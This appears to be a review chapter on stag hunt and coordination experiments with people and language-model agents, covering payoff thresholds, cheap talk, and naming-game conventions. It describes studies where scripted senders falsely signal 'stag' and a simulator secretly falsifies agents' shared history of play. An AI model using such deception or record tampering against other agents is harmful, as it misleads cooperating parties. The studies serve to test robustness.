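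Groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds and learned the group's lowest effort after each one. Vincent Crawford analysed the results in two papers. In the first round, 31% of players chose effort 7 and only 2% chose effort 1 (*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, 1997). Yet 72% of players reached effort 1 within ten rounds (*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, 1991).

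If players consider only the lowest effort, 1, and the highest, 7, choosing 7 gains a player $0.60 when everyone else chooses 7 and loses $0.60 when anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, this means the partner has to choose 7 with a probability above one half. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others has to choose it with a probability above 95%.

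The experimenters then removed the cost of effort for a few rounds, so that 7 was never worse than a lower number. In the first of these rounds 84% of players chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. But within five rounds of the cost returning, 84% chose 1. Unlike the curriculum in Yasir and colleagues' grid world, a period of easy coordination did not help these large groups. Even if 96% of players had kept choosing 7, the chance that all 14 others did so would have been only 56%, barely enough to justify choosing 7.

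Some of the students then played the same game in pairs. When partners changed every round, 37% started with an effort of 7, and efforts then converged very slowly, with little or no trend. Pairs that stayed together usually reached the highest effort. With a permanent partner, it can be worthwhile to keep choosing 7 for a few rounds, because the partner may learn to follow.

Crawford explains why efforts fell in large groups but not in pairs with changing partners. In the pairs, raising effort by one step costs $0.10 and gains $0.20 if the partner's effort is higher, so it is worthwhile if more than half of the population chooses a higher effort. The best reply is therefore the population's median effort. In a large group, the best reply is the minimum of the others' efforts. People's guesses differ, and the minimum of many scattered guesses is well below their average.

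If each of 15 players aims for the previous round's minimum but has a 10% chance of choosing one step lower, the minimum falls in 79% of rounds, since one such error is enough to lower it. If nine players aim for the previous round's median with the same chance of error, the median falls less than once in a thousand rounds. Crawford's estimates suggest that players' uncertainty about each other declined steadily to zero, but by then the groups in the minimum game had drifted to low effort.

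### Stag hunts with systematically varied payoffs

People's choices are easier to compare with the Stag threshold when there are only two actions. Dal Bó and colleagues collected earlier treatments from eight experiments, with 970 participants in 90 sessions. Players changed partners between rounds and could not communicate. By the eighth round, the share choosing Stag ranged from 0% to 90% across treatments in which Stag was not risk-dominant, and in some of those sessions everyone chose Stag.

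Most of these games had thresholds between 2/3 and 4/5, and the experiments differed in other ways too. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran their own, in which mutual Stag always yielded 90 points, mutual Hare yielded 60, and only the payoffs for a mismatch varied. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students played 16 such games at once with a new partner. The table shows the percentage choosing Stag in the last round, with the threshold p* in brackets.

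| | g = 40 | g = 30 | g = 20 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **c = 85** | 50% (0.80) | 21% (0.86) | 11% (0.89) | 9% (0.91) |
| **c = 65** | 84% (0.44) | 36% (0.55) | 20% (0.62) | 10% (0.67) |
| **c = 45** | 96% (0.31) | 80% (0.40) | 40% (0.47) | 19% (0.53) |
| **c = 25** | 97% (0.24) | 96% (0.32) | 91% (0.38) | 57% (0.43) |

Each equilibrium's payoffs are the same in every experimental condition, yet the share of people choosing Stag ranges from 9% to 97%. The payoffs when players' choices don't match can therefore determine which equilibrium people reach, as they do for own-reward learners.

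Risk dominance is a fairly good rule of thumb in these games. A majority chose Stag in seven of the eight games where Stag was risk-dominant, and in none of the others. But risk dominance does not guarantee efficient play. With c = 45 and g = 20, Stag was risk-dominant but only 40% chose it, fewer than in the game with a threshold of 0.80. Sessions of the same game also differed widely. With c = 25 and g = 10, more than 90% chose Stag in one session, while in another the share fell below 20%.

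People can learn to choose Stag even when it is not risk-dominant. Among participants who played only one game throughout, with c = 65 and g = 20, the share choosing Stag rose to a high level although Hare was risk-dominant. When other participants played the same game alongside 15 other games, the share choosing Stag ended at 20%.

Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether complexity caused this difference by giving other participants a single game with five actions. These participants behaved much like those who played a single game with two actions, so the number of actions is unlikely to be the reason. People seem instead to carry expectations from one game to another. In the first round, they chose Stag more often when the neighbouring games on the screen had a larger basin for Stag, though this effect was no longer statistically significant by the last round. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017),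 in *Coordination and Transfer*, found a similar effect in games where payoffs depended on the minimum, median or another such statistic of the group's choices. People who played a random sequence of these games responded less to the current statistic than people who always played with the same one.

The size of Stag's basin, 1 − p*, predicts behaviour better than just whether it exceeds one half. Players chose Stag more often when its basin was larger, both in the earlier experiments and in the new one, and this relation strengthened with experience. In the 16-game sessions, however, basin size had a small effect when Hare was risk-dominant and a large effect when Stag was.

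Aversion to risk doesn't explain these results. A second group of 70 students played the same 16 games for lottery tickets, with each point adding one percentage point to the chance of winning $35. Someone who cares only about money should then maximize expected points, whatever their attitude to risk. By the last round, the two groups did not differ significantly.

### The cost of a wrong reply

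Two games with the same threshold can still differ in how much a player loses by making a mistake. *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compared three games with a threshold of 0.8. The incentive to choose the best reply, which the paper calls the optimization premium, equals the sum of the two mismatch losses, which is D in the gradient equations for two learners. In all three games, a joint hunt yielded 45 and a lone hunt 0.

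| c | m | Loss from Hare against Stag | Loss from Stag against Hare | Premium D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 35 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

For learners that follow exact gradients, D changes how fast they learn but not which equilibrium they reach. Under logit choice, doubling D has the same effect as halving the noise. Roughly in line with this, people with a larger premium chose the best reply more often and responded more strongly to past play. Over the 24 sessions, the average share choosing Stag fell from 62.5% in the first round to 24.4% after 75 rounds, as a threshold of 0.8 would predict.

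The three games also differ in how safe Hare is. A hare hunter's payoff varies by 30 points in the first game and only 5 in the third, while a stag hunter's varies by 45 in all three. A later experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, varied the premium and the ratio of these two payoff ranges separately. Making Hare relatively safer while holding the premium constant sharply increased the share of people choosing Hare. Raising the premium while holding the ratio constant had no effect on that share, though it again made people more responsive to past play.

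All the games in that experiment also had the same threshold. The threshold and premium together determine both mismatch losses, so a learner following the gradient of its own reward would not have responded to the safer Hare.

### Relative salience

People also respond to how much better the good equilibrium is. In *Coordination in stag hunt games* (2024), Rui Silva takes two games from an experiment by Kendall. Up to a constant added to every payoff, the first has h = 14, g = 0, c = 3 and m = 13. The second adds 70 points whenever the partner hunts the stag, so h = 84 and c = 73. Both games have mismatch losses of 11 and 13 and a threshold of 0.54, but a joint hunt beats mutual Hare by 1 point in the first game and by 71 in the second.

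In the first game, the share choosing Stag fell from 64% to 50% over 75 rounds, and in the second it rose from 81% to 88%. Own-reward learners with the same starting policy would have behaved identically in both. The evidence is weak because there were only four sessions of each game. In the first game, one session ended with everyone choosing Stag and another with almost everyone choosing Hare.

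Silva proposes a measure called relative salience that combines both influences. It first rescales the payoffs so that a joint hunt yields 1 and a lone hunt yields 0. If mutual Hare then yields a and a hare hunter whose partner chooses Stag receives b, relative salience is

[e / (e + e^a)] ÷ [e^a / (e^a + e^(1 − b))].

The first bracket compares the payoff when both players hunt Stag with the payoff when both choose Hare, and the second compares the losses from the two kinds of mismatch. A value above 1 favours Stag. Kendall's games have values of 0.97 and 1.38. The running example has a value of 1, which favours neither action.

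Silva tested relative salience on ten experiments, with 33 games, 182 sessions and about 2,500 participants. When relative salience was 0.1 higher, the share of Stag choices was roughly 4 percentage points higher in the first round and 8 points higher in the last. When he included both relative salience and basin size in the same analysis, only relative salience was a significant predictor.

This is weaker evidence against basin size than it appears, because Silva left out games in which Stag is risk-dominant, where Dal Bó and colleagues found that basin size mattered most. Within the range he covers, his measure does seem better. Across the eight games in the table where Hare is risk-dominant, its rank correlation with the final Stag rates is 0.76, compared with 0.38 for basin size.

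The dividing line at 1 predicts Stag too often, though. Six of those eight games have a relative salience above 1, and none ended with a majority choosing Stag. Silva finds that the value must be about 1.15 for the share choosing Stag to stay above half on average, whereas most people soon chose Hare when the value was below 1.

### From people to artificial learners

Group size, the payoffs of a mismatch, and play in early rounds affect both people and artificial learners. In 13 of the 16 games in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, Stag became more common if its first-round share exceeded the threshold p* and less common otherwise, as it would in a population of best-repliers. In the other three games, the share started above p* but fell. Each share is an average over four sessions, so some sessions in those games may have started below p*.

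Early play was even more decisive when van Huyck and his coauthors made payoffs depend on the median effort in groups of nine. According to Crawford, every group converged to the equilibrium set by its first median, which was usually inefficient. But an outcome can persist without the first round having caused it. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that cautious people may choose the safe action every round because they are cautious. With artificial learners, a researcher can test whether the starting point matters by restarting the same agents from a different policy.

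People differ from untrained networks in what they expect before any feedback. In the first round of Dal Bó and colleagues' 16 games, the share of people choosing Stag ranged from 39% to 84%, whereas networks that start from random play choose Stag about half the time in every game. A high human success rate in a game where Hare is risk-dominant is therefore little reason to expect the same from those networks. Language models are a different case because they have learned from human writing.

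People also learn faster than simple reinforcement learners. Crawford reports that a model in which players repeat whatever earned them high payoffs adjusts about ten times too slowly to match the effort experiments. The players seem to have understood which effort was the best reply, even to outcomes they had not experienced. The number of rounds people need is therefore a poor guide to how long a policy-gradient learner will take.

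People can also draw conclusions from what others do before the game. In a 1993 experiment by Van Huyck and his coauthors, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. The price rose to a level that players could recover only at the highest effort, and all eight groups reached that effort within three to five rounds. Without an auction, none of six groups had reached it. Anyone willing to pay that much presumably expected a high effort, and the others could infer this from the price, which an agent that learns only from its own rewards cannot do.

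None of these experiments tests a shared-policy objective. Each participant chose separately and kept their own earnings, so the closest artificial counterpart is a group of independent learners. A participant who switched to Stag had no reason to think their anonymous partner would switch in the same round.

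## Language-model agents in stag hunts

Unlike anonymous strangers in a laboratory, two copies of one language model will often make the same choice in the same round, because they have the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and may receive nearly the same prompt.

These weights stay fixed during play, unlike those of the reinforcement learners above. An agent adapts only because its prompt, the text it receives before each choice, includes the history of earlier rounds. The first round has no history, so the first choice depends on the model's training and on how the researchers describe the game. Further training can change that first choice, as it did for the model that Zarov and colleagues trained on other tasks.

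Copies of a model with the same prompt have the same probability of choosing Stag, but each samples its answer separately. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0, copies nearly always give the same answer. At higher temperatures, they may choose differently. For example, if each of two copies chooses Stag with probability 0.7, their choices differ in 42% of first rounds.

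Agents can make similar choices without reasoning from their similarity. An agent that knew its partner would make the same choice would only have to compare h with m, and would choose Stag in every stag hunt. An agent that treats its partner's choice as separate from its own will choose Stag only if it expects its partner to do so with a probability above p*. Most prompts in the experiments below don't tell agents which models they are playing with, so those agents had no basis for the first kind of reasoning.

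### Copies and mixed groups without messages

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested groups of four agents over three rounds. Stag hunters earned 10 each if all four hunted the stag and 0 otherwise. Hare hunters always earned 3. By the formula for larger groups, Stag is the better reply only if each of the other three chooses it with probability above 0.67.

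The cooperation rate was 0% in groups with one agent each from Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and 52.2% in groups of two pairs, each from a single model family. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family share behavioural patterns that help them coordinate.

The mix of models could produce a similar difference even if no agent benefits from having another agent from its own family in the group. Suppose one family always hunts hares and the other three always hunt the stag. A group with one agent from each family then always fails, because catching the stag takes everyone. But three of the six possible pairs of families leave out the hare hunters, so half of the paired groups would succeed. This fits the reported rates if they count successful hunts rather than individual choices.

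Agents in the paired groups earned an average of 17.9 ± 11.8 points over the three rounds. If 11.8 is a standard deviation, it is well above the 7 or so that independent rounds would produce, so the groups probably tended to repeat their first result, as best-reply learners do.

Ten copies of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, did better. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested copies of the model in six games of 20 rounds each. In the stag hunt, the hunt succeeded only if all ten took part. The threshold in such a game is high for almost any payoffs. It is 0.94 if a successful hunt is worth 20, a failed one 0 and hares 12, and still 0.77 if hares are worth only a tenth as much as a successful hunt.

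By default, each agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The experiment then added between 0 and 90 one-way links, each of which let one agent see a particular other agent's past actions. Each arrangement had 12 seeds, for a total of 180 stag hunt runs. The copies reached the good equilibrium under nearly every arrangement.

If each of the ten agents independently chose Stag 90% of the time, all ten would do so in only 35% of rounds. For all ten to choose Stag in 90% of rounds, each would need to choose it about 99% of the time. These copies must therefore have chosen Stag almost every time, even though a learner that started from random play would have settled on Hare. The threshold describes what an agent should do given its expectations, and a language model already has expectations, or at least habits, from its training.

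Ilami and Heydari included the stag hunt as a control in which agents already coordinate, so extra information had almost no failures to correct. The result therefore doesn't show that information is unimportant in stag hunts. In five of the six games, agents tended to imitate the earlier actions of those they observed. The exception was a game that rewards agents for spreading out. Imitation helps a group that starts by hunting stag, but it could spread hare hunting if many agents start with hare.

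### What comparisons between providers measure

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Two were stag hunts, usually lasting ten rounds:

| Game | h | g | c | m | Stag threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Risky | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |

The paper's main finding is that models cooperate at very different rates, from 1.5% of the time for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But these rates come from ten other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, where a player usually gains by defecting while others cooperate. A model that defects in those games may still hunt the stag when it expects its partner to join.

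The two stag hunts belong to a group of six coordination games, which also includes matching pennies, where one player wins by failing to match. The models seem much more alike in this group, with coordination rates between 62% and 85%. The coordination rate is the share of rounds in which both players make the same choice, so a pair scores 100% whether it always hunts hares or always hunts the stag. Similar rates therefore do not show which equilibrium the models reach, and Affonso does not report separate Stag rates.

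Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. In the stag hunts, the fixed partner always chose one action, always chose the other, or alternated between them. Replying well to all three shows that a model can adapt, but not which equilibrium two copies of it would reach. The other 16 models played against copies of themselves, with five trials per game. Those trials are in the public dataset, so other researchers could calculate the missing rates.

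The study does give good evidence that first moves depend on training. In the first round of the ten-round cooperation games, when neither model had any history to react to, Claude Opus 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.4% of the time. Cooperation rates also changed sharply between generations, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A Stag rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the next version's.

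### One-word messages

Madmoun and Lahlou also let each agent broadcast a single word before choosing. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are nonbinding and sending them doesn't change the payoffs. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in the groups with four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in the groups made up of same-family pairs.

The payoffs suit cheap talk. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so Aumann's objection to talk before the game doesn't apply. A message of "stag" is believable because only an agent that plans to hunt stag benefits from sending it.

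Agents quickly settled on that word, which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Some first tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", which worked less well, perhaps because they name the action less clearly.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the conditions differed in more than the message. The prompt for choosing a word told each agent that its goal in this phase was to coordinate with the others, and asked which word would convince them. The prompt used without messages didn't include this goal, and asked the agent to consider the risk of coordination failure. Part of the gain may come from these different instructions. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same instructions and replace the control group's words with random ones. The paper also doesn't give the number of stag hunt trials.

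The paper reports in its conclusion that newer models showed identical patterns, but it tested them in a public goods game rather than a stag hunt. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview contributed all their tokens with messages and none without. With four players and a multiplier of 4, an agent gets back one token for each token it contributes, so contributing leaves its own payoff unchanged and raises everyone else's.

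When the multiplier was 1.6, each contributed token returned only 0.4 to the contributor. Messages raised contributions in this game from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. Messages are much more useful in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by abandoning a hunt that everyone else has joined.

### Senders that say "stag" and hunt hares

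*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added disruptive senders to the same four-player game. "Byzantine" is a computing term for a component that may behave arbitrarily or deceptively. The disruptive sender was a fixed script that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hares. Each condition had 20 trials of five rounds. The main experiments used the same four models as Madmoun and Lahlou.

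Without a disruptive sender, all four agents hunted together in 77% of rounds. With a disruptive sender, a joint hunt was impossible, so the table shows how often the other agents chose Stag, as a measure of how quickly they stopped trying.

| Disruptive senders | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
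| Two | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, hunting hares half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

The models differed sharply, which the averages don't show. Against one disruptive sender, Mixtral, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently to Hare in every trial of the main four-player experiments, although GPT-4o's count includes some trials in which it hunted hares from the start. Qwen switched permanently in only 11 of 44 trials and Llama in 3 of 13. Among the original four models, those that switched earned 2.42 per round, compared with 0.45 for those that kept trying to hunt stag.

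Persistence lowers an agent's payoff against a script that never hunts stag, but it could help a group of copies. If one copy chose Hare by accident, four persistent agents would probably return to hunting stag together, while four that switch after a single failure would all end up hunting hares. The study doesn't test this because it always mixed models. GPT-4o's behaviour also depended on the group it was in, as it switched permanently in only 10 of 27 trials in groups of five or six.

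The other three agents face a harder problem when the sender hunts hares only half the time. If they always hunted the stag, they would succeed in half of the rounds and earn 5 on average, more than the 3 they could get from hares. But if an agent's two partners each hunt the stag with probability r, its own stag hunt succeeds with probability r²/2, which exceeds the 0.3 needed to match hares only if r is above 0.77. After the first round, the agents hunted the stag much less often than that. They earned 2.37 on average, less than the 3 they would have earned by always hunting hares. A group can therefore give up a worthwhile hunt because its members react too strongly to early failures.

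The researchers set the temperature to 0 and gave each model the same seat in all 20 trials. Without a disruptive sender, the trials therefore repeat nearly the same calculation and differ mainly through small variations in the providers' systems. They are not independent samples of how models behave, and the reported margins of error don't cover how the results might change with different wording.

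### Hiding messages and saying so

El Mir and colleagues then removed the disruptive sender and varied whose messages each agent could see. In a ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central agent saw every message and the others saw only the centre's. Only some prompts disclosed these limits. The table shows how often all four hunted together, with individual Stag rates in brackets.

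| | Everyone hears everyone | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrangement disclosed** | 70% (82%) | 5% (35%) | 0% (24%) |
| **Arrangement not disclosed** | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 80% (88%) |

Missing messages did little harm when agents didn't know about them. El Mir and colleagues conclude that when agents are told about the missing messages, they start to reason about what the hidden players might do, and that this uncertainty destroys cooperation.

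The ring and star results are evidence that disclosure has an effect, but the two rows differ in other ways. The disclosed prompts also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The undisclosed prompts omitted the number of players and the past actions of anyone whose messages the agent couldn't see, so agents had less evidence of earlier failures.

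In the first column, all agents saw all messages in both rows, yet joint hunting was 30 percentage points more common in the undisclosed version, which shows how much difference wording alone can make. The rate was 77% in the baseline, which also gave everyone full access but had no disruptive senders. To measure the effect of disclosure alone, researchers would need to add one sentence about who hears whom and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

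Hiding the communication network from agents would be unsafe if a message they miss could be a warning. In these trials, every agent had a common interest in the hunt, so the messages they missed were mostly harmless promises to join it.

### A false record of play

False information can also enter the history that agents use to adapt. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, each in groups of identical copies: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main setting, an agent that hunted stag earned 4 if at least three of the five agents did so and 0 otherwise, while an agent that hunted hare always earned 2.

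The hunt succeeds even if two of the five agents stay out, so Stag is the better choice when each of the others chooses it with a probability above about 0.39. If the other four each choose Stag half the time, there is a 69% chance that at least two of them do, and Stag earns 2.75 on average. Liu and colleagues call the all-Hare outcome risk-dominant, but Stag does better against partners who choose at random. If all five had to join, the threshold would be 0.84.

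Agents chose in turn and saw the choices already made, which makes coordination even easier. Without corruption, the last agent to choose would know whether its choice could complete the hunt, and earlier agents could anticipate this. The prompt also told agents to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. High rates of Stag in this setting therefore aren't evidence that selfish copies would choose Stag if they moved simultaneously.

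The simulator secretly selected some agents and reversed their choices. If one of them chose Stag, the record showed Hare and a new justification for it, written by the same model. The reversed choice also determined the payoffs. The researchers therefore measured success twice, once using the agents' original choices and once using the reversed choices.

| Agents whose choices the simulator reversed | Enough agents chose Stag | The hunt succeeded after reversals |
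|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse comes directly from reversing the choices, because even if all five agents choose Stag, reversing four choices leaves one stag hunter and the hunt fails. The fall from 97% to 78% is a better measure of how the agents' own behaviour changed. It still doesn't isolate the effect of false reports, since agents also saw hunts fail. A test that changed the record but carried out the real choices would separate the two effects.

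An agent became about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag as the visible share of Stag choices went from none to all. Three simple rules, which estimate this share from the record and compare it with the threshold, matched between 83% and 85% of 2,852 choices. The match rate was lower for Llama 3.1 8B, at about 62%. These matches don't establish that a model calculates a threshold, because agents chose Stag so often that a rule which always predicted Stag might also have done well.

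When a group of copies shares a record, one false entry can lead several agents to make mistakes. They all read the entry and tend to react to it in the same way, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not compare groups of copies with mixed groups, so it is unclear how much the agents' similarity matters.

### Reasoning about a partner over many rounds

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies infinitely repeated games in which agents form beliefs about their partners' strategies and update them from the history of play. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the agents' behaviour eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium without any further training.

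The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In a repeated stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to always hunt the stag, and another for both to always hunt hares. Alternating between the two in step is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by deviating in any round. The agents can therefore converge to an equilibrium in which they always hunt hares, the worst of these outcomes.

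The theorem excludes some games with strongly adversarial payoffs, but it covers every stag hunt. It requires that, for some player, the payoff from committing to a strategy when the partner makes its best reply is at least as large as the payoff a hostile partner could hold that player to. In a stag hunt, a player who commits to Stag earns h if the partner makes its best reply, and a hostile partner could hold that player to m or less.

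Kang's agents use posterior sampling. They draw one possible partner strategy at random, in proportion to how likely they think it is, and plan a best reply to it. As a result, they do not always choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Suppose an agent in the running example assigns probability 0.6 to its partner always hunting the stag and 0.4 to its partner always hunting hares. Stag has an expected payoff of 0.8 and Hare has a certain payoff of 1, so an agent that maximizes expected payoff chooses Hare, but a posterior sampler chooses Stag 60% of the time.

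If two copies start with these beliefs, both hunt stag in 36% of first rounds, both hunt hare in 16%, and they mismatch in 48%. A harsher penalty for hunting stag alone would not change these shares, because stag is always the best reply to a partner who is certain to hunt stag. Whenever the copies match, each takes the other's choice as evidence that it will continue, and both repeat it, so the first draw can determine the outcome.

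After a mismatch, each copy expects the other to repeat its last action, so it switches to match. They mismatch again, and neither of the two strategies they considered fits what they have seen. Kang's proof rules out such cases by assuming that agents initially give some weight to how their partners really play. This condition is hard for copies to meet, because each copy's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the other.

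Kang also analyses agents that only predict their partner's next action and respond to it. These agents eventually come close to an equilibrium of the single-round game, but they generally can't sustain cooperation that relies on future rewards or punishments. This limitation matters less in a stag hunt, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium of a single round. The agents can sustain either stag hunting or hare hunting.

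Kang ran copies of Qwen 3.5 27B in five repeated games, from the prisoner's dilemma to marketing promotions. The experiments compared the unmodified model with one version that predicts only the next move and another that samples a partner strategy and plans ahead. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed the theory's predictions, including the advantage of planning ahead where cooperation depends on future rounds. However, all the copies came from one fairly small model. Also, reaching some equilibrium is not evidence that agents prefer the better one.

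### Lessons in the prompt and remembered games

Lessons from earlier games can also change the outcome agents reach. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play several short games before a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts. Agents with these lessons earned 153.6 on average, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games.

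When the researchers replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", average payoffs rose to 251.1. The earlier games were the same, so the lessons seem to have lowered payoffs. Many of the lessons were that cooperation collapses in short games, and agents applied them to a longer game where cooperation could have lasted. People in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiments also carried expectations from one game to the next, but researchers can edit a language model's lessons and run the same agents again.

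Models' answers may also draw on discussions of the stag hunt in their training data. Madmoun and Lahlou, El Mir and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all named the game in their prompts and called the actions stag and hare. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompts also described hunting hares as the safe outcome and hunting together as the best collective one. A model could then repeat such a discussion without working out the payoffs.

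Affonso replaced the action names with neutral letters and randomized their order, which removes the most obvious clue that the game is a stag hunt. But the standard game has the same payoffs as the stag hunt in van Damme's *Strategic equilibrium*, so a model could still recognize it by its payoffs.

A stronger test would keep the familiar names but change the payoffs, for example by adding to the running example the bonus that makes Hare payoff-dominant. An agent that merely associates the word "stag" with the best outcome would still choose Stag. An agent that aims for the highest joint payoff would choose Stag in the original game and Hare in this one. An agent that best-replies to a fixed belief would make the same choice in both.

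## Conventions in populations of language-model agents

A group of ten stag hunters is small enough for each agent to see how the whole group is doing. A larger population can settle on a convention even if no agent knows that the population exists. Researchers use the naming game to study how this happens. In this game, agents meet in pairs and each tries to choose the same name as its partner.

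### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with copies of one language model at a time. It repeats four steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list of letters every time.
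3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the result to its memory, which holds its last five meetings and appears in its next prompt.

The prompt tells agents to maximize their own points and doesn't mention a population, so nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of the four populations came to agree on a single letter. Three did so by about round 15, where a round is enough meetings for the whole population to take part. Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents and populations that chose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

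With two names, this is a pure coordination game, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favours either name. Experiments with equal payoffs, including all the naming-game experiments below, can test for bias and lock-in, but not for how agents choose between a high payoff and a safe one. There seems to be no published experiment in which the competing conventions of a language-model population have different payoffs. Flint Ashery and her coauthors suggest studying unequal payoffs in future work.

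### Preferences that appear only in groups

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were interchangeable. Individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most began with A, and their populations agreed on A. But populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents favoured particular letters even though individual agents showed no significant bias in their first choice among the ten letters.

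The researchers traced this bias in Llama 3.1 using only two letters, Q and M. An agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with a coin toss. It almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch.

The asymmetry appeared after two mismatches, so a test of single agents without a history would miss it. After mismatching with M and then Q, an agent chose M next with probability 0.85, but after mismatching with Q and then M, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. By the third meeting, agents therefore chose M about 56% of the time. Their partners then saw M more often, which strengthened the bias.

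Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by extracting each model's policy. They gave the model every possible memory of up to five meetings (1,365 for a game with two words) and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. A simulation can then look up these probabilities instead of running the model. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words from a benchmark on stereotypes.

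Interaction between agents could strengthen, create or reverse a bias. For example, a single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The four models had nearly identical first choices between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

Group size also affected which word won. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small population, but their effect averages out in a large one, where the same word wins every run that reaches agreement. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended at "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew. The size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Tests with 24 agents can therefore produce either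 convention even when a large population would always reach the same one.

Agents may also agree because they start with the same preference. Bin Tareaf (2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*) ran a similar game with open-weight models and at first showed every agent the ten names in the same order. Conventions formed mainly because the agents already favoured the same name. If each agent chose the same name with probability 0.9, for example, at least 81% of first meetings would match before any learning.

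When each agent saw the names in its own order, seven of eight models still coordinated but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The eighth no longer coordinated reliably. A shared list order doesn't explain Flint Ashery and her coauthors' results, since they shuffled the list. But copies of a model often share a prompt in practice, so the order of a list could determine their first convention. In a stag hunt, such a shared default could affect whether the population starts above or below the Stag threshold.

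Bin Tareaf also tested a version that rewards mismatches, to check whether agents respond to payoffs or repeat a familiar experiment. That version still doesn't let agents choose between a better convention and a worse one.

### Committed minorities

A population that has agreed on a name normally keeps it. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how firmly it holds to the name by adding agents that always used the other one. The critical mass is the smallest share of such agents that makes everyone else switch.

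The critical mass of committed agents needed to change the name a population used ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and it also depended on which name was already in use. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48, but agents in that population remembered only their last three meetings, so the comparison between models is not exact. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker name without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the critical mass was about 25%.

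Values in this range that are much lower or higher than 17% suggest that agents favour one of the names. The critical mass is about 17% in either direction for a very large population of agents that have no preference between names and choose whichever name most of their last five partners used. For example, suppose such a population has agreed on Q, and 20% of agents then always play M. By chance, about 6% of the others will have met M at least three times in their last five meetings, so they switch. This raises the overall share of M to about 25%, which makes about 10% of the others switch, and so on until everyone plays M.

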